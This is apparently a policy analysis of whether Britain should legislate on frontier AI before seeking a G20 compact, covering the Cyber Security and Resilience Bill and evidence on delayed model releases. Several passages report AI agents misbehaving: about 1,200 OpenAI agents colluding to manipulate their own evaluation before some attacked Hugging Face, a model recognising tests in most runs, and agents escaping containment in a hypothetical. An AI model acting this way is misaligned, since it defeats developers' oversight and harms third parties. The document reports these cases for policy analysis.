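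The remaining argument is that Britain could look hypocritical. Burnham wants developers to report incidents rapidly and accept independent checks, but a country that disliked the Compact could ask which British law requires either. An Act would give British negotiators an answer. Chi Onwurah has already raised a similar question, writing to the AI minister in September to ask what reporting requirements applied to incidents like the attack on Hugging Face and whether they were adequate.

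Ministers can reply that they are not avoiding any duties and will accept the same ones as everyone else, at the same time. This would be more convincing if they had said which duties they mean. Chris Elmore, a Foreign Office minister, told MPs in a written answer on 27 November that full details of the UK's G20 priorities would come after the Miami summit.

Even a strict Act might not satisfy the United States. Most frontier developers are American, so both a British statute and a British-drafted Compact would mostly burden American companies, and the US government could still object that Britain was regulating another country's industry.

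### Whether other governments would listen more

These are all reasons why other governments *should* trust Britain more, but the people calling for a law have offered very little evidence that those governments would.

In the summary of *Guardrails for growth*, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists domestic legislation and an international convention among five "interlocking" approaches, and warns that each has limits if pursued alone. The opening chapter describes a commercial route to influence, in which Britain could gain a say in how AI develops by exporting AI assurance (services that test AI systems and check claims about them). In these passages, the committee argues for action at home and abroad, but does not claim that passing the legislation would help to win the convention.

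The committee also left most of the international question for later. Its report deals mainly with domestic measures, and the chapter on the UK's international leadership, which it calls "a window of opportunity", is about two pages long. Alongside the report, it invited evidence on how the UK could secure a global convention on AI safety and security in 2027. A convention is usually a treaty, so the committee may want something stronger than the Compact Burnham has described.

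In September, before the October hearing, *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) also treated national and international rules as separate questions. It suggested asking the companies whether the law should require safety tests before release, and which common international requirements should be mandatory.

Other supporters of a law say even less about influence abroad. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), a summary of its report, the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked the UK to keep playing a leading role at AI summits and to seek to join international agreements, reasoning that AI harms are global. It did not suggest that a British law would strengthen Britain's position. The organisations that wrote to Burnham in November did not mention influence abroad. Sobel's bill has an international aim,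 but the parts of Sobel's speech that Pinsent Masons quoted were about British sovereignty and the danger of a superintelligence built inside the UK.

The Tony Blair Institute advised ministers to build on Britain's existing leadership, which it did not attribute to any statute. It also wanted British rules to be consistent with American and European ones where geopolitics allowed. Technology companies also told the human rights inquiry that they would welcome more harmonised standards worldwide, according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*. If Britain has to match its law to other countries' rules, passing that law does less to make it a leader.

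The United States and China matter most to international AI rules, but they are the least likely to be swayed by a British law. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, an article for the think tank Chatham House, argued that the UK can lead through its G20 presidency but needs the support of both countries. Washington's stated objection is to new oversight bodies, and a British Act would not remove it. An Act might even strengthen that objection, because a separate AI regulator would fit poorly with the Carolina Principles. Giving the job to AISI, as ControlAI suggests, would avoid creating a new body, but at some risk to the trust that gets AISI access to models. A British law would probably have more influence on governments that already favour common rules.

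The European Union's experience is another reason to doubt that other powers follow whoever legislates first. The EU passed a broad AI law early and has a much larger market than Britain. But the charity Glitch observed in *AI: Regulating For Rights* that the EU has since been rolling back its proposals and protections, for fear of ceding technology and power to the United States or China. Glitch wants stronger regulation and signed the November letter, so it had no obvious motive to play down what a law can achieve. A government can weaken its own rules and still influence those of other countries, but this is not what one would expect if others tended to follow the first to legislate.

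The capacity argument is the strongest, because Britain would need a law to enforce the Compact whether or not that law impressed other governments. But the law only has to be ready when the Compact takes effect, so ministers could take a bill through Parliament during 2027 while negotiations continued.

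## The case for international agreement first

Burnham's government prefers to agree common principles with other countries before passing more law at home. According to Business Quarter, Burnham gave this answer when the Liaison Committee asked him on 30 November whether there would be a dedicated AI bill. He also conceded that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which gives ministers ways to add further requirements, does not fully deal with AI's wider problems. His disagreement with supporters of a dedicated bill is therefore largely about timing.

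Earlier in the session, he disclaimed any "monopoly on the wisdom" and said the UK was "moving into our convening role in the G20", according to the Liaison Committee's official transcript. He offered his four guardrails as the start of a conversation, which would help because "then we are all talking the same language", as Byrne recorded. This fits with having no bill yet, since a convener who arrived with a finished Act might struggle to persuade other countries that the text was still open.

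### Why principles might come before a statute

The best argument for seeking international agreement before legislating is that most frontier AI developers are abroad, and AISI's letter of 29 November makes that argument stronger than it was in 2024. According to a summary on a German blog, ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), the institute told Burnham that companies now use their most capable models internally for months, partly to build the next ones, before any government tester or customer sees them. Some of these models may never go on sale. A British duty to submit models for testing before release would not cover the months of internal use, and would never apply to a model that stayed inside the company.

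Parliament could regulate Google DeepMind's work in London on its own, but only the United States can inspect most other frontier AI developers on site. An international agreement that included the United States could therefore cover activity that a British Act can't. But the US government opposes global rules, so the most useful agreement is also one of the hardest to reach.

A national rule might also clash with a later international one. Suppose Parliament passed an Act in mid-2027 that made developers report any incident in which a model harmed someone outside the company. If the G20 then chose a wider definition that included incidents in which a model broke out of a test but did no damage, developers would have to work with two definitions and Parliament would have to amend a law only months old. British negotiators might also defend the narrower definition because it was already in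 British law. These problems are real, but an enabling power would reduce them.

The speed of change in AI is a good reason to keep technical detail out of an Act, but a poor reason to wait for the G20. Tests before release now reveal less than they did in 2024. According to ai-monitor, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra recognised that it was being tested in 85% of runs, although the testers had tried to disguise the tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it does in use. If Parliament had written the testing methods of 2024 into an Act, it would probably be rewriting them now. But international texts are usually harder to update than statutes. A government with a majority can amend an Act in weeks if it wants to, while the G20 would need every member to agree to a change.

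The 2008 financial crisis, which Burnham cites as a precedent, only partly supports the government's plan to seek international agreement before legislating. Britain already had a bank regulator with statutory powers when the crisis began, whereas it has no such regulator for frontier AI. Governments were also changing their own laws while they negotiated. Parliament passed a new Banking Act in February 2009, weeks before G20 leaders met in London.

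### What other ministers had said

The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had defended the lack of a bill on different grounds that autumn. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, wrote to him on 16 September about the government's approach to regulation. Narayan (2026) replied a week later, referring Byrne to an article he had published on the subject in the Times. He wrote that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He neither promised nor ruled out a bill in the letter, and he did not mention waiting for other countries.

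Narayan said at the Labour conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", and in October he promised to legislate wherever necessary. Both statements are compatible with that letter. Hardly anyone would disagree with either, because the dispute is over whether a frontier AI bill is necessary. He came closest to addressing this in a written statement on 12 October, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), in which he told MPs that the government could not rely solely on AI companies to assess and manage the risks of their own technology.

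This sounds like an argument for legal powers over those companies, but two of the three measures he announced would help Britain cope with an incident without obliging developers to prevent one. These were stronger government cyber defences and a specialist team for major incidents involving AI agents. The third was to consider how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could better protect essential services. That might lead to new duties for developers, but its purpose is much narrower than that of the 2024 bill.

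The government gave another reason in its late reply to the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 20 November. According to Business Quarter, it stressed the continuing role of existing specialist regulators. Baroness Lloyd had made much the same argument in the Lords in June.

Ten days later Burnham put international principles first. The two positions are compatible if existing regulators are to handle the use of AI in settings such as hospitals and workplaces, while the G20 agrees principles for the developers of frontier models, who have no specialist regulator. That division would be sensible, and it would mean that the reply to the human rights committee gives no reason to oppose a frontier AI bill, though ministers have not said so.

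### The urgency of AISI's letter

In their letter to Burnham, de Zoete and Burnikell gave figures on how much AI research is now done by AI. According to ai-monitor, Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development, up from less than 1% in February. For every day they worked, OpenAI's researchers each directed almost six eight-hour days of work by AI agents, up from half a day at the start of the year.

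Human checking has not kept up with AI agents. ai-monitor reported that about 30,000 agents work at once on Anthropic's internal platform, and that people read about 50 of the roughly 100,000 records an automated monitor flagged. The letter also included new details about the July attack on Hugging Face. Around 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other coordinated for five days to manipulate their own evaluation, and about 700 of them then took part in the attack. OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face reported the break-in.

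Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, quoted AISI's directors as saying that there are no known methods for making a model consistently act as its developers intend. But the directors called it highly uncertain how far the automation of AI research would go. The Straits Times attributed to their letter the statement that self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", but in the official transcript those words are Burnham's own comment, made between two quotations from the letter.

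The same evidence can also support the case for passing a British law quickly. If the danger is growing month by month, a summit in November 2027 is late, and Burnham told MPs that the decisive decisions would be made in this period. Parliament could act sooner on whatever it has the power to regulate. The attack on Hugging Face shows that such a law would need more than a duty to report incidents, which would have achieved nothing during those five days because OpenAI did not know it had anything to report. The law would also need to require developers to monitor and contain the agents they run internally. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of such controls among the ten gaps it identified.

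Pressure for domestic rules has grown since Burnham spoke. On 4 December the chair of the Commons technology committee called for urgent regulation after warnings that AI could threaten the encryption protecting the internet, according to PoliticsHome's *Urgent Regulation Needed Over AI Threat To Encryption, Says Tech Committee Chair* (2026).

But the same letter can support putting the talks first. The automated research is happening mostly in American companies, where a British Act would have little effect however quickly it passed. If ministers have only a few months of real influence, they may do more good by negotiating with the US and other governments than by taking a bill through Parliament. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, called in September for a multinational treaty to regulate AI development after warnings from Anthropic researchers, one of whom had resigned, according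 to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Urgency alone therefore does not settle which should come first, but it counts heavily against any plan that gives no developer a new duty before the end of 2027.

### If each level waits for the other

Seeking international agreement before legislating could easily cause such a delay. The Manchester Compact would need national laws to bind any developer, and every other G20 member can reason as Britain does. Canada might hold back its own law until the G20 had agreed, then wait to see whether France and Britain carried out the agreement before burdening companies that operate in Canada. Each government could reasonably justify waiting by pointing to the others, and the Compact might exist for years without giving any company a new duty.

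Britain can pursue a bill and a negotiation at the same time, though, because much of what an Act would do does not depend on what the G20 agrees in Manchester. Some of the business committee's ten gaps do depend heavily on other countries' views, such as which risks are acceptable and what safety evidence a developer should produce before release. Fixing British answers to those in 2027 would make little sense if the G20 were about to agree on common ones. But protection for whistleblowers is a matter for British employment law, and a power to require access to models would be useful under almost any standard the G20 might choose. Parliament could settle these now and leave the rest to secondary legislation.

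Ministers already work this way on cyber security. In October they tabled a clause on foreign AI companies without waiting for the Manchester summit. They could answer, correctly, that protecting British hospitals and power stations is a narrower task than regulating how companies build AI. But the clause shows that they do not think every rule for foreign developers has to wait for the G20.

### A timetable that would show a plan

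Whether the government is sequencing or postponing will show in its dates. It has set one for the Compact and none for a bill. Working from the summit in November 2027, a credible timetable might look like this:

| When | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | In the standards paper due before the Miami summit, AISI identifies the standards that would need legal force |
| Early 2027 | Ministers open the consultation on frontier AI that they promised in early 2025 |
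| Around May 2027, if the session lasts a year | The King's Speech includes a frontier AI bill |
| Before November 2027 | Ministers publish the bill, with the legal powers drafted and the technical standards left for later |
| Early 2028 | Ministers ask Parliament to approve the Compact's standards, or British ones if the G20 has not agreed any |

The most important alternative is the one in the last row, a promise to legislate by a fixed date whatever happens in Manchester. If a British law depends on a G20 agreement, any one member can delay it by holding out. A fixed date would prevent that. It would also add a firm commitment to Burnham's concession that the world cannot wait for the summit before it acts.

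Starting only after the summit would leave little time before the next general election, which is due by August 2029. Ministers who began consulting in 2028 would have about eighteen months to finish the consultation, draft and pass a bill, make the detailed rules and set up a regulator. Any work they didn't finish would fall to a government that might not want it.

The consultation is the earliest good test of whether the need for international agreement explains the delay. It would cost very little and could not conflict with anything the G20 later agreed, so that need would not explain a failure by ministers to open it by the spring of 2027.

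## The case that a UK statute would change little or cost too much

Some sceptics doubt that a British law would be worth having, whatever its timing, because an agreement on frontier AI depends on the United States and China, and a British Act would hardly affect what either decides. Others object that a strict Act could harm Britain, which relies on American companies for its best models and on American goodwill for much else. Both objections could be right, since an Act could harm Britain without influencing other governments.

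### Agreement between the United States and China

Krasodomski wanted both the United States and China to join an agreement because, if either stayed out, its companies could carry on as before and companies in the other would complain that the rules handicapped them. He was writing about such an agreement, not British law, but it is hard to see why Donald Trump or Xi Jinping would decide on global rules based on what Parliament had passed.

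Britain also has few other ways to press them. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) described the UK as a global leader in coordinating work on AI safety, but without America's influence over the industry, the EU's market power or China's weight. In a 2026 Chatham House interview, *We are at a moment of peril with AI*, the writer Sebastian Mallaby called for urgent regulation but expected that Europe would have to follow America's lead.

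The US and China have already started talking about AI without Britain as chair. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). The channel is for communication and does not limit what developers build, and Wu reported no major breakthroughs at the summit. A wider agreement would therefore still add something, but neither government needed a British law or invitation to agree to the channel and the dialogue.

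Burnham's 2008 precedent supports the sceptics, because he starts with the American president opposed. Gordon Brown, the last British leader to chair the G20 according to Enikos, had American support because the financial crisis had begun in the United States and Washington also wanted tighter rules.

### How firm the American position is

Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that he would not "stifle growth" of AI, which he described as bigger than the industrial revolution, as Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reported. He said the United States would instead watch AI closely through its Department of Justice. Three weeks earlier, at the G20 meeting in North Carolina, American officials had presented their country's lighter regulation, in contrast to the EU's, as a model for others.

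The campaign against new AI governance could make it harder to pass a British law as well as to reach a British-led agreement. Stan (2026) points out in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* that national governments cite the G20's wording when they act at home. An opponent of a new British AI regulator can now quote the Carolina Principles, which the UK has endorsed.

The Trump administration was less settled on AI policy at home. Curi (2026) reported in *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* that the administration had finished but not published a framework for reviewing some frontier models before release. Officials were also debating whether to create a regulatory body for AI like FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under government supervision. David Sacks, an outside adviser to Trump, opposed a new body and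 said "a thicket of laws" already applied to AI.

A week after the UN speech, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with Trump. (His administration calls all AI "super intelligence", not only the hypothetical systems that Alex Sobel wants to ban.) According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

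This comes close to Burnham's third guardrail, under which independent experts would check how developers manage risks. The US government evidently accepts some outside checking of its companies if it is voluntary and American. That makes a Manchester Compact that calls for auditors more likely, but it also strengthens the sceptics' case, because the United States accepted this much while Britain had no frontier AI law.

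A British Act could still add legal force. It might require any developer that sells a frontier model in Britain to give AISI its auditor's report and say what it had done about the findings. This would cost developers little if they had already paid for the audit. It would also avoid creating a new inspector that the US government might object to, though the US government could still dislike a foreign law that used an American process. Britain would gain information that a company could not stop providing when it became embarrassing.

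### A coalition of middle powers

Britain's other possible partners are middle powers, countries with some international influence but much less than the United States or China. Several want more regulation than Trump does. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, called for regulation of AI and large technology companies at the same UN assembly, and Canada signalled before the North Carolina meeting that it would argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argued in October that such countries increasingly see the need to cooperate, and that Britain should help them do so. Its earlier *What the Burnham government should do in its foreign policy* (2026) recommended "coalitions of the willing" as an overarching aim of British foreign policy, including during the G20 presidency.

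For a country that hosts few frontier developers, a national law may be the main way to influence them. Its government has little influence as an owner, funder or military customer, but it can set conditions for selling in its own market. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, observed that Europe consumes AI built mainly by American and Chinese labs but has very little impact on it.

A government's leverage over developers depends on how much they want its country's customers. A company might give up sales in Britain to avoid a duty it strongly opposed, but it would be less willing to give up Britain, France, Germany and Canada together. These governments would have to agree on the same conditions, and a British Act could either serve as their shared text or make one harder to agree on, depending on how much it left open.

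However, an Act would add little to the convening role that Burnham has mostly claimed. Aspen Digital credited Britain with "immense convening power" as a global moderator, even though it described the country as having diminished influence and depending on both the United States and China for new technology. Britain gained that power without an AI statute, and it will also chair the G20 in 2027.

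### What the study of delayed releases found

One economic objection is that a strict law could delay British access to AI models. Smith argued in October that Britain has no general-purpose AI developer of its own and depends on American and Chinese models. British companies also need the best models quickly for cyber security. Smith gave the example of a flaw that researchers had just found, using OpenAI's tools, in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate 70% of websites use. If a strict law delayed a model by three months, attackers elsewhere might have better tools than British defenders during that time.

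The main evidence that rules delay models comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a paper by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). GovAI researchers collected 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. They checked whether each model reached the EU and the UK later than the United States, or never arrived, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

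| | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld, relative to the US | 7% | 11% |
| The same for Meta, the company with the highest rate | about 15% | about 26% |
| Longest wait for the model then ranked most capable | none | 71 days, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus |

The 7% figure for Britain comes to about 26 releases in eight years. Even the EU's 71-day wait for Claude 3 Opus did not affect software developers, who could build on the model from the same day as Americans. GovAI found that delays had generally become less common, and that no publicly released model reached Britain or the EU late in the first five months of 2026. Smith cited the 7% figure to show that regulatory friction "is already delaying" British access, but it is an average over eight years and does not describe 2026.

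GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases in its data mainly to regulation. In nine other cases, the main cause seemed to be something else, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. A company's reasons are hard to judge from public sources because companies seldom explain a late release fully, and those that want lighter rules have a motive to blame regulation. No one can observe when the same model would have been released in the UK under different laws.

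The difference between Britain and the EU is better evidence that regulation matters, because the EU had more delays despite having similar data protection laws. GovAI thought this was probably because European regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. The EU is also a market with many more languages and has other technology laws that Britain lacks, which could explain some of the difference. But the comparison suggests that a regulator can avoid some of the delay by explaining its demands early.

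The study cannot show the effect of a frontier AI law. The main regulatory barrier it identified was data protection, especially the rules on training models on personal data, and image, audio and video features faced more problems than text features. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed anything, but the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied for only ten months of the study period, and the EU could not enforce them until August 2026, after the data ended.

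Supporters of a bill can reply that Britain had these delays without any frontier statute, so going without one does not guarantee access. That is true, but if existing law sometimes delays models, a badly designed new law could add to the problem. John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, wanted policymakers to consider delays as one factor when they design AI rules (quoted in Markeviciute, 2026, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*).

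The risk of lost access is a much stronger argument against licensing than against reporting. A company can report an incident or protect a whistleblower without changing its release date. A duty to submit a model for testing might cause no delay either, if the testers worked while the company was running its own checks. But a licensing rule that made companies wait for a regulator's approval could hold up every major release, and a company in a hurry might launch elsewhere first.

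### Access that Washington can withdraw

The American government caused the most serious recent interruption. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable and Mythos, and they did not return until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Fable had been widely available, while Anthropic had offered Mythos only to selected organisations. GovAI's researchers noted the withdrawal, although the order came just after the period they studied, and suggested that American security concerns may now limit European access more than regulation does.

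In *Andy Burnham's AI Question*, Manthorpe described a "major panic" among AI thinkers outside the United States, who urged their governments to act. Burnham was then about to become prime minister, and Manthorpe found that AI was not a priority for his team.

Both sides of the argument over a British law can use this episode. Opponents can say it proved how exposed Britain is, and that Britain should therefore avoid annoying Washington. Their worry is most plausible for models that companies release only to selected organisations. GovAI listed three from early 2026: Mythos, GPT 5.5 Cyber and GPT Rosalind. A company or the US government could exclude British organisations without announcing it, and nobody in Britain could easily prove that a new law was the reason.

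Supporters can reply that Britain had no frontier AI law in June and still lost access to the models, so avoiding legislation had not made that access secure. Access that another government can end overnight is also a weak basis for leadership. If AISI's standing abroad depends on testing the newest American models, its expertise could go out of date whenever Washington restricts them.

But an Act would not solve this problem. Suppose Parliament required Anthropic to give AISI a model that American export controls forbade it to share. The company would have to break one country's law, and it would almost certainly obey the law of the country where it has its headquarters, staff and computers. To make access more secure, Britain would need an understanding with the American government, a domestic developer or help from other countries, and an Act could at most give it something to bargain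 with.

An understanding with Washington is the most likely of these, at least for now. In early July, Burnham's advisers were reportedly planning to move away from what they saw as a "US-centric" AI strategy, and UnHerd (2026) asked whom they wanted Britain to turn to, given that the United States and China dominate the field. By September, Burnham had used his UN speech to announce an AI defence partnership with the United States to protect critical national infrastructure, though he gave no further detail (Stan, 2026). The partnership suggests that the two governments can disagree about global rules and still cooperate on security. A statute that put duties on American companies would test that cooperation more than a speech did.

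### Investment and the Tech Prosperity Deal

The UK government also wants American investment. In September 2025 the two governments announced the Tech Prosperity Deal, a non-binding memorandum on cooperation in AI and other technologies, and American technology companies promised to invest £31 billion in Britain. According to The National (2026), by April 2026 one of the agreements in the package had stalled and Trump had reportedly frozen talks on the deal. Its columnist concluded that Britain needs American technology far more than the United States needs British technology.

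Losing investment could also reduce Britain's influence. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) argued that Britain's industrial assets and its geopolitical leverage reinforce each other. If so, a law that drove data centres and research laboratories elsewhere would leave Britain with a smaller technology sector and less to offer in negotiations.

The stalled deal is poor evidence that a frontier law would do this, though. The National reported that people blamed high energy costs and regulation for the stalled agreement, at a time when electricity rates were about 75% higher than before 2021. The regulation they blamed was not a frontier AI statute, because Britain had none. Trump's reported complaints were about Britain's tax on large digital companies' revenues and its refusal to relax food safety rules.

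Those complaints do show that Washington will link technology to unrelated disputes, and it could easily add an AI law aimed at American developers to the list. Trade talks could also restrict what such a law contained. Modern trade agreements, including Britain's with Japan, often stop governments from requiring companies to hand over source code before they can sell their software, with exceptions for regulators. If Britain accepted a similar clause from the United States with only narrow exceptions, developers might use it to resist handing over a model's inner workings for testing. Ministers who expect to pass a frontier law later would need to protect that option in any trade deal they sign first.

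Some researchers think that avoiding regulation also has an economic cost. Centre Think Tank's *AI leadership requires legislation* (2025) warned that the lack of clear statutory rules could erode investors' and developers' trust, because companies do not know what Britain will eventually require of them. It also expected Britain to fall behind in shaping global norms. The point about uncertainty is reasonable after two years of promises and postponements, but ministers could also end the uncertainty by ruling out a bill.

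The Bennett School at Cambridge (2025) described a longer-term problem. Public services adopt AI from established technology companies, and British AI firms struggle to find the large customers they need to grow. Competition policy could help diversify supply, but it is sidelined when intervention seems to threaten foreign investment, so dependence on the established companies deepens. A frontier safety law would do little to create British suppliers, but fear of losing foreign investment could keep delaying it, since each year of dependence gives ministers more to lose. Ministers have not always given way to that fear, and in April 2026 Britain was still charging the digital services tax despite Trump's objections and the frozen talks.

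## How much binding frontier AI law the UK has

British law regulates much of what organisations do with AI, but almost nothing in it obliges a developer to make a frontier model safe while building it. A bill in its last stages would add powers over AI in essential services. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote that the UK "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance". Ministers reply that existing laws already apply to AI, and in October Smith warned that the government was about to gain very broad powers over AI companies. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different stages of a model's development and use.

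### Laws that already bind developers

A frontier developer already has several legal duties in Britain. Data protection law restricts how it uses the personal data of people in the UK, and copyright law restricts what it copies there. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, anyone buying control of a company that does certain kinds of AI work must first notify the government, which can block the deal. Breaking these laws can be very expensive, but a company could obey all of them and still release a model that helps people make biological weapons.

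Regulators mostly encounter AI systems after deployment. The Joint Committee on Human Rights reviewed existing protections and grouped the problems by stage. Those before deployment included problems in design, development and regulators' pre-market testing. These early stages matter even more for frontier models, because their dangerous capabilities arise in training.

Section 248 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly on harms from illegal AI-generated content (Rough, 2026, *AI safety*, House of Commons Library briefing). Ministers had not used this power by mid-October, so it did not yet bind any developer. They also probably could not use a power aimed at illegal content to require, for example, tests for hacking ability, because courts can strike down regulations that go beyond the purpose Parliament intended.

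### What the AI clause would do

The more important power is in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates 2018 regulations requiring operators of essential services to secure their computer systems and report serious incidents. Ministers introduced the bill on 12 November 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025). At that point it was a fairly conventional cyber security bill. It extended the 2018 regulations to large data centres and to firms that run other organisations' IT, and let regulators designate "critical suppliers", companies whose failure could disrupt an essential service.

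The government tabled the AI clause on 19 October 2026. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described its purpose as finding out how AI cyber security incidents happen and preventing repeats. Smith's account makes it sound much broader. As Smith describes it, ministers would have wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and require them to test their own models, and could impose sanctions on any that refused.

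A developer in California would come within reach through its British customers. Smith explained that if an energy company or a data centre uses an AI model, the developer could count as a critical supplier. As introduced, the bill set four conditions for that status:

1. The company supplies goods or services directly to an organisation that the regulations cover.
2. It relies on network and information systems to do so.
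3. An incident affecting those systems could disrupt the service that the customer provides.
4. The disruption would probably have a significant effect on the economy or on daily life in some part of the UK.

None of the conditions concerns where the supplier is based or how big it is. Narayan defended this in committee in February 2026, telling MPs that size was an imperfect proxy for risk and that the critical supplier provisions could bring in smaller providers (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate*, 2026).

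The word "directly" in the first condition could exclude many developers, though. An energy company may well get its AI from a cloud provider or a software firm that has built a product on someone else's model. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are even harder to bring under this condition, because the developer may not know that the energy company exists. Smith thought that developers of open-weight models could be covered too. If so, the October clause goes well beyond the original test, and the detailed regulations will need to define how far.

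Smith gave no figure for the sanctions. For the most serious breaches, the bill as introduced allowed fines of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. If ministers apply the same ceiling to AI rules, a developer with a turnover of £20 billion could be fined £800 million. Collecting the fine from a company with few assets in Britain would be difficult, but most frontier developers have offices and customers there that they would not want to lose.

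Most of the substance is still to come. Telecompaper reported that secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow the clause. Those regulations would have to define an AI incident and specify which models developers must test, what they must test for, and who would carry out inspections. The rules for ordinary critical suppliers are similarly incomplete. PauseAI UK (2026), which campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development, complained to MPs in January that the bill would let regulators designate a supplier but set no baseline duties for it.

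A Cabinet Office press release of 12 October, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), gives some idea of what ministers want the regulations to cover. In it, the government promised to explore how to better protect essential services against loss of control, meaning autonomous systems that evade human oversight, and how organisations could identify and report near misses. For example, if an engineer stopped an agent from switching off an alarm at a water company, nobody would be harmed, but other water companies would want to know.

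### How the clause got into the bill

The bill had been in Parliament for eleven months before the clause appeared. MPs had considered something like near-miss reporting in February, when the Conservative spokesman Ben Spencer moved an amendment on incident reports. According to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026), it would have required organisations to say whether an incident involved a type of machine-learning failure new to their sector, even if someone had prevented the damage. The government took up a similar idea eight months later.

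The King's Speech in May carried the bill over into the new session, according to Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026). Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that MPs debated new clauses on 16 June, including one on the risks of foreign state ownership. The bill then went to the Lords, where peers kept raising AI. Baroness Kidron proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the definition of a relevant digital service. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) explains that she wanted to find out whether the definition already covered large language models and chatbots, so it was still unclear after nine months in Parliament whether the bill applied to ChatGPT.

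Other peers wanted to expand or limit the state's powers. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) includes an amendment on inspection and enforcement powers for AISI. In another, Lord Clement-Jones questions a power that would let ministers use regulations to rewrite the consultation and scrutiny requirements for a code of practice. He was following up a recommendation from the Lords committee that examines such powers.

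In August the government itself revised the part of the bill that lets ministers give directions when national security is at risk, as a later UK Parliament list of amendments shows. *UK gov floats new essential services measures in Cyber Security and Resilience* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that the government was also considering banning essential services from buying from risky vendors. Neither measure was specifically about AI, but both could matter if ministers saw a particular model as a security risk.

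Smith complained that the AI clause arrived too late to be examined properly. The government tabled it at the last stage at which peers could make substantial amendments, and Smith expected Monday 26 October to be the only real chance to scrutinise it in either House. Only a week before tabling it, the Cabinet Office had promised to work through the detail of any measures with parliamentarians and technical experts.

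The complaint is mostly fair, because a power to inspect and test the products of the world's most valuable AI companies would normally get more attention than this one is getting. MPs did get another opportunity on 24 November, when they considered the Lords amendments, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). But MPs debate the changes only once at that stage, and no committee takes evidence on them line by line. The consultation will let companies and experts comment on the regulations, but Parliament will hardly be able to amend them.

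On 28 November, Business Quarter reported that the bill was still going through Parliament. So when Burnham set out his guardrails two days later, the AI clause was close to becoming law but did not yet bind anyone.

### The same model in a power company and in a laboratory

Suppose a British electricity company uses an AI agent, built on an American developer's model, to plan maintenance. The agent disconnects the wrong substation, and 200,000 homes lose power.

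Whether or not the bill passes, the 2018 regulations require the electricity company to take appropriate steps to secure its systems and to report a significant incident to its regulator within 72 hours. The blackout would very probably count even though nobody attacked the company, because the regulations cover accidents as well as attacks. The bill would also require an initial report within 24 hours and introduce tougher fines. The regulator could ask why the company let an agent control a substation without a human check, and penalise it if the answer was poor.

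The developer would have no duty to report the blackout under these rules today. Its contract with the electricity company might require it to help, and the company might sue it. If the bill passes, the regulator could designate the developer as a critical supplier, provided it supplies the model directly and the other conditions are met. Ministers would still have to make regulations before they could require the developer to test the model or let inspectors in. If those regulations were strong, the next blackout could lead to an official examination of the model, which no British regulator can currently demand on safety grounds.

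Now suppose the developer is still training the model in California and has not released it. Thousands of agents running on an early version help the developer's staff write code. The agents escape their test environment and break into another company's servers, much as OpenAI's agents did in July.

No British safety duty applies to the developer in this version. The developer supplies nothing to an essential service, so a regulator has no grounds to designate it. It does not have to tell AISI that the model exists, restrict what the agents can do or report that they escaped. If they broke into a British hospital, the hospital would have to report the incident, but the developer would not. Prosecutors would also struggle, because the basic hacking offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires a person who intends to gain access and knows it is unauthorised, and a company surprised by its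 own agents would probably have had neither that intent nor that knowledge.

If the laboratory moved to London, British courts and inspectors could reach the company easily, but they would still have no frontier safety rule to enforce. The bill, as introduced, would require the operator of a large British data centre to protect its buildings and systems, but not to check what its customers were training.

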